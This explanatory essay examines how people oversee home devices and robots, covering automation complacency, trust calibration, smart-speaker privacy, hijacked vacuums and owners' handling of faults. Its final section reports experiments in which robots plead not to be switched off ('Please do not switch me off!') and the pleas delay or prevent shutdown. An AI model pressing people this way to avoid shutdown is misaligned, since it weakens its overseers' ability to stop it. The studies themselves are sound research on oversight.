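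Seeing a mind in the vacuum may change the owner's estimate of its error rate, but not the error rate itself. If the owner with the allergy thinks the vacuum knows what it is doing, and so guesses that it misses a room on 0.5 per cent of runs, they will see no point in checking. They would be right not to check if the guess were correct, as it might be for a very good mapping vacuum.

Attributing intentions could also make checks less effective. An owner who sees a dirty hall on the map might think the vacuum decided the hall was clean enough. If this kind of thinking halves d to 0.4, an owner who still checks half the runs will miss 3.2 errors a year, close to the 3.68 missed by the owner who hardly checks.

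Complacent people can also miss the evidence that they should check more often. If d is again 0.8, someone who makes 100 checks a year has about a 20 per cent chance of finding no errors. Someone who makes only 20 has about a 72 per cent chance, and after a year without finding an error they may well conclude that the vacuum never goes wrong.

Researchers have used similar reasoning to judge people who supervise automation at work. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation, so researchers can compare how people monitor with how they ought to. Without a standard like this, researchers can't distinguish someone who has sensibly turned to other work from someone who has been careless.

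### How steady automation makes people miss failures

People can stop watching a machine without thinking it has a mind. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

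For some people, the automated routine's reliability stayed the same throughout, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

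A vacuum that has finished its rounds every evening for months is like consistently reliable automation, and its owner nearly always has something else to do. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. The comparison with homes is loose, though, because a vacuum's owner can look at the floor afterwards.

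People who say they trust machines don't necessarily monitor them less. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues that measured people's tendency towards complacency with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4 per cent of the failures and low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

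In these experiments, erratic gadgets seemed more wilful than steady ones, and people were better at catching failures when reliability varied. An unreliable vacuum might therefore lead its owner both to see more of a mind in it and to watch it more closely. If a survey found that owners who talk about their vacuums' moods were also the most watchful, the vacuums' faults could explain both the talk and the watchfulness.

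### A self-driving car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested whether making a machine seem more humanlike increases trust. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second used a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third used the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. The voice explained the car's features and what was about to happen, using nearly the same script that the experimenter read aloud to people in the unnamed self-driving car.

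After a drive of about six minutes, people answered questions about the car. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them, in a crash the researchers had designed to be practically unavoidable. The researchers measured how much people's heart rates rose, and independent raters judged from videos how startled each person looked.

| | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
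|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Self-reported trust (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness after the crash (standardised) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Share of the second drive spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The researchers concluded that a humanlike mind increases trust, and their combined measure of trust was higher for Iris than for the unnamed self-driving car. But the difference came mostly from how calm people were after the crash. Self-reported trust did not differ reliably between the two self-driving cars (p = 0.14). A familiar voice might make people calmer without changing how well they expect the car to drive.

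The scale for "humanlike mind" is also a problem. People rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Someone could give a self-driving car high marks on all four just for being well engineered, so it isn't surprising that these ratings went together with trust in the car's driving. They hardly measure whether people thought Iris had feelings or meant well.

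The result on looking away is the most relevant to oversight. People watched the road almost as much with Iris as with the unnamed car, so there is no sign that the name and voice made them less vigilant. However, everyone was watching nearly all the time, which left little room for a difference to appear. They were also new to the car and knew that researchers were observing them. An owner who has had a device for a year is in a very different position. (People also blamed Iris less for the crash than the unnamed self-driving car, but the other vehicle had caused it.)

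### A faulty robot in a house

Trust matters more when a machine asks for something it shouldn't. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, which looks like an ordinary home. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, as if to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, but the friend's robot was there.

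In one condition of the experiment, the robot worked properly. In the other, it carried out a choice incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way. In both conditions, it then made odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Then it gave the visitor the password to the friend's account.

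Visitors rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, so they had noticed the faults. But they were about as willing to do what it asked as people whose robot worked properly. The main report of the experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), adds that their willingness depended on the type of request, for instance on whether they could undo what the robot asked them to do.

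The visitors' own explanations suggest several causes for what looks like a serious failure of oversight. Twenty-six of the 40 said, in effect, that they were just following instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or wouldn't normally behave like this, and six expressed regret. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher, and someone who pours juice into a plant because a researcher seems to want them to isn't trusting the robot.

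One visitor did trust the robot more generally, explaining that "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately". That is trust in the people who made the robot, and it doesn't require believing that the robot knows or wants anything. A household might rely on a well-known brand in the same way.

Neither version of the robot was designed to be more humanlike than the other, so the experiment doesn't show how attributing intentions affects obedience. But it does show that people's answers to a questionnaire about trust can be a poor predictor of what they will do. Lee and See describe other research that found a mismatch in the opposite direction, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

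### An attentive robot dog that makes mistakes

The clearest evidence that a machine can make up for poor work by seeming to care comes from Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*. Eighty students each teamed up with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes. Symbols on some of the cubes helped them decipher a two-word message. A hidden operator controlled the dog, which behaved in one of four ways:

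| | Attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | Finds useful cubes and follows the student around | Finds useful cubes but waits in place |
| **Incompetent** | Finds only one useful cube but follows the student around | Finds only one useful cube and waits in place |

The attentive dog also did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless.

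Next, the students did nine puzzles in which they had to pick the missing shape from four options. Before each answer, the dog walked to the option it recommended and stood by it. The researchers had told everyone that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes. The dog got the three easiest puzzles right, then gave wrong answers to five of the other six. The researchers counted how often students chose the same wrong answer as the dog.

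Students who had searched with an incompetent dog followed more of its wrong answers if it had been attentive, about as many as students whose dog had been competent. The same pattern was clearer in the questionnaire on trust in the dog's abilities. When the dog was competent, attentiveness made no reliable difference to either measure.

Interviews suggest that both ways of thinking about a machine's intentions contributed to trust. Among students with an attentive but incompetent robot dog, 68 per cent expressed high trust in its abilities. One reasoned that because it "sensed me", it must be sophisticated and therefore reliable. Another trusted it because they felt they could count on it, even though it wasn't always right. Others forgave its mistakes because they made mistakes themselves.

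The students with a competent dog also made an error that Lee and See's account of calibration would predict. They followed the dog's wrong answers to abstract puzzles, even though its skill at finding cubes was little evidence that it could solve them. They seem to have trusted the dog as a whole instead of judging each ability separately. An owner could similarly assume that a vacuum that cleans well can also safely monitor a pet's water bowl.

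Each group had only about 20 students, and the difference in how many wrong answers they followed was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05). The experiment also lasted a single session and used a novel, expensive robot. A happy dance might be much less persuasive after dozens of repetitions, especially if the robot leaves the floor dirty.

### Intelligence and feelings in language models

The robot dog's attentiveness may have made it seem both clever and caring, so it is hard to say which impression mattered more. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separated intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from experience, such as emotions and consciousness. Participants rated a language model on both kinds of capacity and did a task in which they could change their decisions after seeing its advice.

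People who thought the model was more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it was more able to feel tended to take less. So believing a machine has feelings doesn't necessarily lead people to trust it. But the study measured beliefs people already had, so it can't show that those beliefs caused them to accept or reject advice.

This is consistent with the results for the robot dog, because believing that a machine can feel is different from believing that it cares about you. A moody assistant also seems to have feelings, but few people would want its advice on their heating bill. The dog showed interest in what the student was doing, and its apparent feelings were always supportive.

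Many people already see language models as better at thinking than feeling, a view that seems to encourage them to take the models' advice. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below everything except robots for experience, the capacity to feel. If owners see a speaker that runs on a language model in the same way, most of them already believe it has no feelings, so a warning about the kinds of question it gets wrong would be more useful than a warning about that.

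### Limits to the effect of a humanlike design

A machine's performance usually affects trust more than its manner does. Manor and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that performance and reliability are the main influences on trust in a robot's abilities. Errors at the start of an interaction can lower trust for a long time, and people lose more trust when a reliable robot starts to fail than when a robot has performed badly from the start. If a new vacuum falls down the stairs on its first day, giving it a name is unlikely to restore its owner's trust.

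*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Humanlike features had a moderate positive effect on people's responses overall, but no positive effect on how well people did their tasks. The results depended heavily on the setting. Waytz, Heafner and Epley point out that earlier studies often changed how humanlike a robot looked without checking whether people saw more of a mind in it.

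Humanlike behaviour may have more influence after something goes wrong. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. Trust fell sharply when the robot failed. After the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust recovered by 44 per cent in the task where it delivered materials and by 38 per cent in the one where it gathered information.

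People's ratings of the robot's communication accounted for most of the recovery, and its perceived competence recovered only partly. That is reasonable, because an apology gives no information about whether the robot will fail again. If a vacuum apologises for missing a room but still has a dirty sensor, any trust it regains makes the owner's judgement of its reliability less accurate. A message such as "I couldn't find the dock, so please wipe the sensor" would help the owner more than an apology.

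### Displays and prompts that improve calibration

One remedy is for a machine to show how uncertain it is. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, tested this with 59 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through snow, and one of two groups had a display that continuously showed how well the car could handle the conditions. Drivers with the display trusted the car less and took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road.

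The drivers watched less overall but were better prepared when it mattered, perhaps because the display told them when it was safe to look away. Counting how often people look at a machine would not have shown this improvement, and might even have given the impression that the display made drivers careless.

Another approach is to prompt people only when they seem to trust a machine too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes using a simulated drone. They could use its automatic inspection, which became less reliable in some weather, or do the job by hand. A program compared each person's choices with the drone's reliability and showed a cue when the person was relying on it too much. These simple cues significantly improved how well people's trust matched the drone's reliability.

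The program could do this because the researchers knew how reliable the simulated drone was in each kind of weather. A vacuum's maker would have to estimate its reliability in a home with unfamiliar rugs. Too many prompts could also backfire, since Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. An owner who gets messages every evening about a possible missed patch will soon stop reading them.

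Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do, which suggests a remedy that needs no new technology. An owner could set aside a few minutes a week to look through the vacuum's cleaning maps, instead of half-watching it while cooking. This is an inference from a flight simulation, and a weekly check would work only for faults that can wait that long.

For a vacuum, the most useful display would probably show which runs are worth checking. Suppose the vacuum in the earlier illustration flags 20 of its 200 runs as uncertain, and two of the year's four errors occur in those 20. An owner who checks only the flagged runs will catch 1.6 errors on average and miss 2.4. Checking runs at random would take five times as many checks, 100 in all, to get the same result.

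## What owners miss when they treat a connected device as a plain appliance

Checking a device more often only helps if its owner knows what to check for. Someone who thinks of a mapping vacuum as a motorised broom may inspect the floor every evening but never ask what the robot has stored about the house, where it sends that information, or who else can steer it. This kind of under-attribution is an easy mistake because people don't need to ask such questions about plain appliances like toasters.

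Most of the evidence comes from interviews with owners, many of them technology enthusiasts, and from news reports about particular incidents. Interviews are good for finding out what people haven't thought about, but a poor guide to how common those gaps are.

### Treating a thermostat like a tap

People misunderstood home controls long before those controls were connected to the internet. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) uses interviews in Michigan to describe two ideas of how a thermostat works. In the "feedback theory", it is an automatic switch that responds to room temperature. In the "valve theory", it works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. The feedback theory is roughly right, but the valve theory is wrong for a furnace that runs at a single speed.

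Kempton interviewed 12 people closely and found that two held the full valve theory and at least three held part of it. From a few small studies, he made a rough estimate that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the theory. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62 per cent of residents said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full.

People who hold the valve theory don't realise that the thermostat measures the room's temperature and regulates the heat by itself, so they try to regulate it themselves. In one New Jersey house, automatic records suggest that someone changed the setting at least once an hour whenever anyone was awake. Kempton suspected that the household held the valve theory, but he hadn't interviewed them and acknowledged that they might just have disagreed about the temperature.

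The more accurate theory was also the more anthropomorphic. A farmer said that once the house was warm enough, "she'll kick off automatically", and other people spoke of the thermostat feeling cold. Kempton summed up their idea of the thermostat as a little person with a switch. The picture works because the little person can only turn the furnace on or off, and can't make it run harder when the room is colder.

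A wrong theory can also give good results. One woman's husband, who held the feedback theory, insisted that turning the heating down at night saved no fuel because the furnace would have to reheat everything in the morning. He was wrong, since a cooler house loses less heat. Someone who thought of the thermostat as a tap, with a lower setting using less fuel, would have got this right.

This makes the valve theory hard to dislodge. Three people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk their spouses out of it. One man, Bill, worked out during his interview that his parents' furnace must regulate itself, but seven months later he said he had forgotten the idea and probably gone back to his old habits. Other people may never test their ideas. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* examined a year of records from smart radiator valves in 47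 flats and found that residents in about a quarter of the flats hardly touched the controls.

### A thermostat that learns from its dial

Turning the dial on an ordinary thermostat sets the temperature until someone turns it again. A learning thermostat can also use that adjustment to set later temperatures, so turning the dial today may change the temperature next week.

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American homes with a Nest thermostat, and ten households also kept diaries for three weeks. The Nest took about a week to build a schedule from its owner's adjustments and then kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it switched to a temperature meant for an empty house.

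One man turned down his Nest thermostat because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat. A person would have understood that the daughter was a guest, but the Nest learned the change as part of his routine. He was now thinking of uninstalling the device, though he had been happy with it six months earlier.

These owners knew that the Nest thermostat learned, and many had bought it partly for that reason, but they didn't understand how it learned. One couldn't tell whether it was still learning. Another wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it. Most of those who had installed the device were technically skilled men, so a typical buyer might well have understood less.

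Owners had no clear idea of how the Nest learned, so they had to guess why it went wrong. One was working at home when the Nest registered the house as empty and let the temperature rise to about 80°F (27°C). He turned the feature off, but still walked past the sensor every hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. Another deleted some unwanted entries from the schedule, found that the Nest had stopped learning, and concluded that this was "probably my fault".

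Owners could also miss a failure completely. One discovered that the Nest had failed for several days to detect that the house was empty, and so had run the air conditioning during the hottest week. The same owner had earlier called the device "arrogant" for overriding a chosen temperature, so talking about a machine's personality evidently doesn't guarantee that someone is keeping track of what it does.

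Thinking of the Nest thermostat as a learner helped one man. He had played with the dial constantly in the first week, and the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three adjustments a day so that the Nest would have less to memorise. Limiting his adjustments would have been pointless with an ordinary thermostat, which doesn't learn a schedule from them.

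### What speaker owners thought happened to their recordings

A thermostat's owner can feel when the room is too cold, but a speaker can send a recording to a company's servers without anyone sensing it.

In 2017, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 people who used smart speakers and 17 who had decided against buying one (*Alexa, Are You Listening?*, 2018). The users had thought hard about where to put their speakers, but only so that the devices would pick up their voices well, and none mentioned privacy as a reason. One said they had never connected smart speakers with privacy until the interview.

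Many participants reasoned that the companies couldn't be recording everything because storing and searching so much sound would take too much computing power. One non-user thought a speaker could record a conversation but added, "I don't think it's intelligent enough to remember". But a speaker doesn't need intelligence to keep a recording. Lau and colleagues also pointed out that even if recording everybody is impractical, a company could still collect everything about particular people if compelled to.

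Smart speaker users generally trusted the manufacturers not to pass on their data. But when someone uses a "skill", an add-on made by another company, that company receives the command. Thinking of the speaker as a single device that answers questions leaves out all these companies and their staff. According to *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, people were surprised to learn in early 2019 that Amazon employees were analysing Alexa recordings.

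Not every unworried owner underestimated the speakers. One user said that his privacy was in the hands of "Amazon and their cloud", not the device, and that the company already knew so much about him that a little more didn't matter. He understood the system reasonably well and accepted it, so better knowledge would not necessarily have changed what he did.

These interviews are now old, and people know more about voice assistants than they did in 2017, but they may use that knowledge to judge devices it doesn't fit. In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) described to 19 Americans a household robot that had a camera, a microphone and an internet connection and could map a home. All 19 owned a smart device and had used a chatbot. Most explained what a social robot was by comparing it with a technology they knew, commonly Alexa or ChatGPT.

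Comparing the robot to a speaker helped participants think about recordings, which worried about half of them. It helped less with movement, because a speaker doesn't move. Only a few were concerned about the robot finding its way around, although one woman imagined it digging through her purse to look at her credit cards. Participants were responding to a description, and might have thought more about movement if a robot had followed them around their homes.

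### People who see what the robot sees

In 2020, development versions of a Roomba took photographs inside testers' homes, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a young child. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), citing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that the images went to Scale AI, which hires workers around the world to label pictures for training AI. Workers in Venezuela reportedly shared them in private online groups.

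*Now A.I. experts have this warning about bringing tech into your home* (Pringle, 2023) reports that the testers were employees and paid volunteers. According to Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, iRobot said the testers had signed agreements for the recordings to go back to the company for training. So these weren't vacuums that ordinary customers had bought, and the testers had reason to know the robots were collecting pictures.

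Some iRobot beta testers had no idea that people would look at images of them. A forum thread, *irobot says beta testers do not have a right to privacy*, quotes MIT Technology Review's account of a tester called Greg. He knew that his data would help improve the robot's artificial intelligence, but not that low-paid contractors abroad might see everyone the camera had captured.

Thinking of the vacuum as a creature wouldn't have helped Greg either. If he had imagined the robot itself looking and learning, it would have seemed that only the robot and the household saw the pictures. He needed to ask which other people would see them.

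### Strangers at the controls

Sometimes a connected device seems to act with intent because a person is controlling it remotely. In May 2024, Minnesota lawyer Daniel Swenson was watching television when his Ecovacs robot vacuum began making a noise like "a broken-up radio signal", ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reported. In the vacuum's app, he saw that someone outside the household was using its live camera and remote control.

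Swenson took this for a glitch and rebooted the vacuum, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). He also changed his password, but the vacuum started up again and a voice shouted racist obscenities through its speaker. It stopped only when he switched it off, and according to PC Gamer, he has kept it in the garage ever since. Tom's Guide reports at least three such cases within a week, in Minnesota, Texas and California.

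Suspecting a glitch was reasonable at first, since glitches are much more common than intruders. Suppose that only one in 1,000 strange noises from a vacuum comes from an intruder. Suppose too that the app always shows a second user when there is an intruder, and wrongly shows one in 1 per cent of glitches. After seeing the second user, the owner should put the chance of an intruder at about 9 per cent:

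0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

A glitch would still be the more likely explanation, but the owner should switch the vacuum off anyway. That means missing one evening's cleaning, while leaving it on means accepting a one-in-eleven chance that a stranger is watching the living room. Swenson told ABC, according to Futurism, that he thought of the camera catching his children or himself undressed. An owner who thinks of a vacuum as a plain appliance may never weigh this risk, because they consider only whether it is working or broken.

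Once the shouting through the robot vacuum began, attributing intentions was the best way to predict what would happen next, but the intentions belonged to a person rather than the robot. That person wanted to frighten the family and would probably try again. A quieter intruder would have been much harder to detect, since a vacuum normally goes into bedrooms to clean.

### When the person is a partner

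An intruder needs to break in, but a partner or former partner may already have the password. Suppose a woman's ex-husband set up the heating before he moved out, and he now turns it down from his phone on winter evenings. She finds the radiators cold and calls a repairer, who finds nothing wrong. The heating could be doing this for several reasons:

| Possible cause | What she might notice | What she could check |
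|---|---|---|
| A fault | The room cools although the setting hasn't changed | The boiler and the temperature sensor |
| A learned schedule | The setting drops at much the same times each week | The stored schedule |
| A motion sensor that misses her | The setting drops when she has been sitting in another room | Whether walking past restores it |
| Her ex-husband | The setting drops at odd times, perhaps after an argument | Which accounts and phones have access |

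If she thinks of the thermostat as a plain appliance, she will probably stop at the first row. If she says the heating is tormenting her, other people may think she is imagining things, though she would be nearly right. She may be unable to check the last row because he controls the account. If she removed his access, he would know she had found out, so she may be safer getting advice from a domestic abuse service first.

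This example is hypothetical, and the interview studies above didn't set out to recruit victims of abuse, so they can't show how often it happens. They do suggest that the person who didn't set up a device is at a disadvantage. In Lau and colleagues' study, three users didn't know their speaker had a mute button, and two of them lived with the spouse who had installed the speaker. One of these two also didn't know it kept recordings.

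The study also includes milder examples of owners monitoring other people. One man looked through his speaker's recordings to find out what his house sitters had asked it, and admitted this was "a little voyeuristic". The sitters may not have known he could do this. Marky, Prange and colleagues (2021) found in *Roles Matter!* that visitors to smart homes had a limited understanding of what the devices collect, which made it harder for them to protect their privacy.

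### Whether calling a device a tool keeps people responsible

Someone could object that a vacuum is a tool, and that calling it one keeps responsibility with people. People chose to send the Roomba's pictures to contractors. Ecovacs sold a vacuum with a security flaw serious enough for ABC journalists to demonstrate a takeover of the same model. If we talk about what the robot "decided", the people responsible may find it easier to avoid blame.

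Owners who see a connected device as a tool don't necessarily take charge of it. NIST, the US standards agency, interviewed 40 smart-home users and found that they often didn't clearly understand how companies collect and use their data. They also felt little responsibility for reducing the risks, because they had few options or didn't know how to use them. NIST adds that manufacturers that make money from data may have an interest in making privacy controls hard to find.

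Seeing a device as a simple tool can even lead an owner to blame the wrong person. One man thought he had broken his Nest by deleting some settings, and blamed himself for behaviour that the system's instructions barely explained.

A telephone is a better model for a connected device than a toaster, because people know that someone may be on the other end of a telephone without thinking the telephone itself has a mind. An owner who thinks of a camera-equipped vacuum this way can still hold people responsible for what it does, and has a reason to ask who those people are.

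### Lights, activity records and explanations

Makers can show owners more of what a device is doing. Some of Bell and colleagues' participants wanted a light or sound to signal when the robot was collecting data, and a few wanted to be able to delete its records or cover its sensors. One asked for a "kill switch" that would stop all recording.

However, an indicator light can show only what it was designed to show. According to IBM, iRobot said its test vacuums used lights to signal when they were taking pictures. Even a tester who noticed the light every time couldn't have learned from it that a worker in Venezuela would see the picture.

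Owners also need a reason to believe a control works. Of the 17 speaker users Lau and colleagues studied, eleven knew about the mute button, but only two used it, and one of those did so mainly to stop his child playing with the speaker. Neither fully trusted it to turn the microphone off. Nine people first thought of unplugging the speaker instead, and one explained, "I understand how electricity works". Two others assumed that the button silenced the speaker's voice, as a mute button does on a television remote.

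Manufacturers have reasons to keep signals about what a device is doing discreet. Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 people who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft for *From Rights to Rites*. One described softening the announcements that a device was recording so that they wouldn't interrupt conversation, because "ethics should still feel polite". The staff's usual compromise was a small permanent cue, with a fuller explanation for anyone who asked. That suits an owner who is already curious, but someone who thinks of the device as a plain appliance won't ask. Staff also treated a long silence from users as a possible sign of discomfort, although it could equally mean that the household hadn't noticed anything.

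Activity records have had mixed results. Fifteen of the 17 speaker users knew they could review their past commands. Eleven did so to see what they had said or to find funny exchanges, and only one had ever deleted anything. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019), a survey of owners about their recordings, also concluded that people underuse the privacy controls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Award-Winning Paper*.

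The Nest thermostat's record of when the heating and cooling had run was more useful. One owner saw that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day, raised the setting by one degree, and found that it then ran only six or seven. The record may have been more useful because he already wanted to know about the cost of cooling his house. But most owners looked at it less once they had settled on a schedule.

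Explanations can change how people feel about a device without making them better at overseeing it. In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2023) gave 1,314 users of voice assistants different descriptions of how an assistant worked. Information about privacy reduced their privacy concerns, while information about trust made them more concerned about whether the assistant was trustworthy. Participants' own explanations of the assistant showed that they understood wake words well, but not the risk of a malicious skill imitating a genuine one. The survey didn't test whether anyone would notice a problem at home, but an owner who feels reassured might check the device less.

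Yang and Newman suggested giving explanations in small pieces while people are using the device, since few of their participants wanted to study how it learned. They also proposed letting owners mark a change as an exception. When the man with the pregnant daughter turned the dial, the thermostat could have prompted him to choose whether to save the new setting or use it only during her visit. The prompt would have shown him, when he needed to know, that the thermostat learned from his adjustments as well as carrying them out.

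The woman with cold radiators would need something else, such as a list of recent changes that shows which phone each one came from. The list would have to be on the thermostat itself, because her ex-husband has the app.

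## What owners do about a fault: repair, shutdown, blame and reports

Suppose a robot vacuum gets stuck on the same door threshold twice a week. Its owner can lift it over, remove the threshold, switch the robot off for good, blame the robot or its maker, or report the fault to someone who could change the design. Lifting the robot or removing the threshold solves the problem for that household, so the owner has little reason to report it.

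Researchers have studied these responses separately. The evidence on repair comes from people's homes, while the work on switching robots off took place in laboratories and the work on blame mostly used written scenarios. Nobody seems to have followed a single fault from when an owner notices it to when the maker hears about it.

### Repairs that become housework

For *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (2021), Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues talked to 27 people in 24 Danish households about robot vacuums, mops and lawnmowers. Twelve households gave interviews by phone or online, nine showed the researchers round their homes, and three that had never owned a domestic robot tried one for ten days.

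The robots only did the cleaning or mowing. People had to clear the floor beforehand, maintain the robot and free it when it got stuck. Nearly all the robots ran far more often than their owners had ever vacuumed or mowed by hand, so people had to do these jobs more often too. One household forgot to clear the lawn, and the mower shredded a towel and broke down. One parent never ran the vacuum while out, because it might suck something up in the children's rooms, stop, and waste the whole run.

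Many households dealt with repeated breakdowns by changing the home. They removed door thresholds, bought longer legs for a sofa and put up fences to keep a mower out of a lake. One owner's robot could get into the bathroom but not out, so the owner shut the door before every run.

Shutting the door is a sensible form of oversight, since it restricts where the robot can go. But it also hides the fault. The robot no longer gets stuck, so its activity record looks fine, and a visitor wouldn't guess that it can't clean that bathroom without getting stuck.

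People may do all this less out of fondness for their robots than to avoid vacuuming by hand. Sung and colleagues' Roomba enthusiasts put up with flaws, which might suggest fondness, but the Danish interviews point to a more practical motive. The owner who most enjoyed maintenance ("It gives me satisfaction to clean the vacuum robot") said that vacuuming by hand was far worse. Most participants wanted a robot they would neither see nor hear, and one said, "I don't want anything to do with it!"

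Working around a fault can also take less effort than reporting it. Lifting a vacuum over a threshold takes ten seconds, while contacting the company might take half an hour and achieve nothing, so even an owner with no affection for the robot could reasonably keep lifting it. Schneiders and colleagues were studying work and breakdowns, not attachment, so their interviews can't show whether fond owners work around more faults than indifferent ones.

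None of the participants came close to thinking that their robot wasn't worth the extra work. The study probably overstates how tolerant owners are, because the researchers recruited partly through Facebook groups for people with domestic robots, and someone who had given up on their robot vacuum was unlikely to be in such a group. By contrast, two of the nine Swiss households that Fink and colleagues followed stopped using their robots.

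Repair also tends to fall to one person. In 17 of the 20 Danish households with more than one member, the same person always looked after the robot. In two of these households, a partner at home would text or phone the one who was out to ask them to start it, although both had the app. The person most likely to see a fault may therefore never have dealt with one.

### Hesitating to switch a robot off

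If a robot vacuum is dragging a lamp by its cord, someone needs to stop it quickly. Several experiments have tested whether people are slower to stop a robot when it is lifelike, though none of the robots was doing any harm.

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play Mastermind, a colour-guessing puzzle, with the cat-shaped iCat robot for eight minutes. The robot gave either clever or poor advice. It was also either agreeable, asking whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. Everyone had heard that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality. When people went to switch it off, it begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

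All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, but some took much longer than others:

| Average time to switch the robot off | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Clever advice | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor advice | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Each of the "clever" groups had only eight people, and each of the others had 11. Times in the slowest group also varied widely, so one or two very reluctant people could account for much of the difference. Bartneck and colleagues asked readers to treat the results with great care.

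The robot that gave poor advice is the closest of these to a faulty machine, and people were quicker to switch it off. If owners behave similarly, they should switch off an obviously broken vacuum with little hesitation. A device that seems clever and helpful while doing something harmful would be more worrying, because its owner might leave it running to see what it was trying to do.

In a later experiment, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with the small humanoid robot Nao. Nao joked and talked about itself with some people and kept strictly to the task with others. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao called out, "Please do not switch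 me off!" and said it was scared.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Some of the 13 said they felt sorry for Nao or didn't want to act against its will, but others said they were curious about what it would do next, were worried about pressing the wrong thing, or had been free to choose. So we can't assume that all 13 believed the robot was afraid.

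Those who did switch off an objecting robot took 10.0 seconds on average, against 4.7 seconds for a silent one. The delay was longest, at 14.4 seconds, after the strictly task-focused conversation, although the researchers had expected the chatty one to have more effect. They suggested that an emotional plea clashed with people's impression of a businesslike machine. If they are right, surprise as well as sympathy can slow people down.

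People also had trouble with the button. Of the 71 who tried to switch Nao off, only 36 managed it in one attempt, eight needed between four and seven attempts, and some needed help. All 71 had seen where the button was a few minutes earlier. In an emergency at home, an awkward switch could easily delay shutdown more than any feeling for the machine.

A vacuum's lack of a humanlike body may make little difference to whether these findings apply to it. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2007), in *The Perception of Animacy and Intelligence Based on a Robot's Embodiment*, repeated the Mastermind game with 62 people in Kyoto. Some played with the iCat and others with Robovie II, which is over a metre tall and has arms. How long people hesitated did not differ significantly between the two groups.

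But both of those robots talked and pleaded, which a vacuum normally doesn't do. A vacuum also stops by itself after every run, and its owner knows it will start again with its map intact. A speaker that answers back is more similar, but muting it doesn't threaten to erase anything. The nearest household equivalent to switching off those robots may be a factory reset or an exchange. The household that hesitated to send back its Roomba, Spot, faced a permanent loss, as the people with the iCat thought they did.

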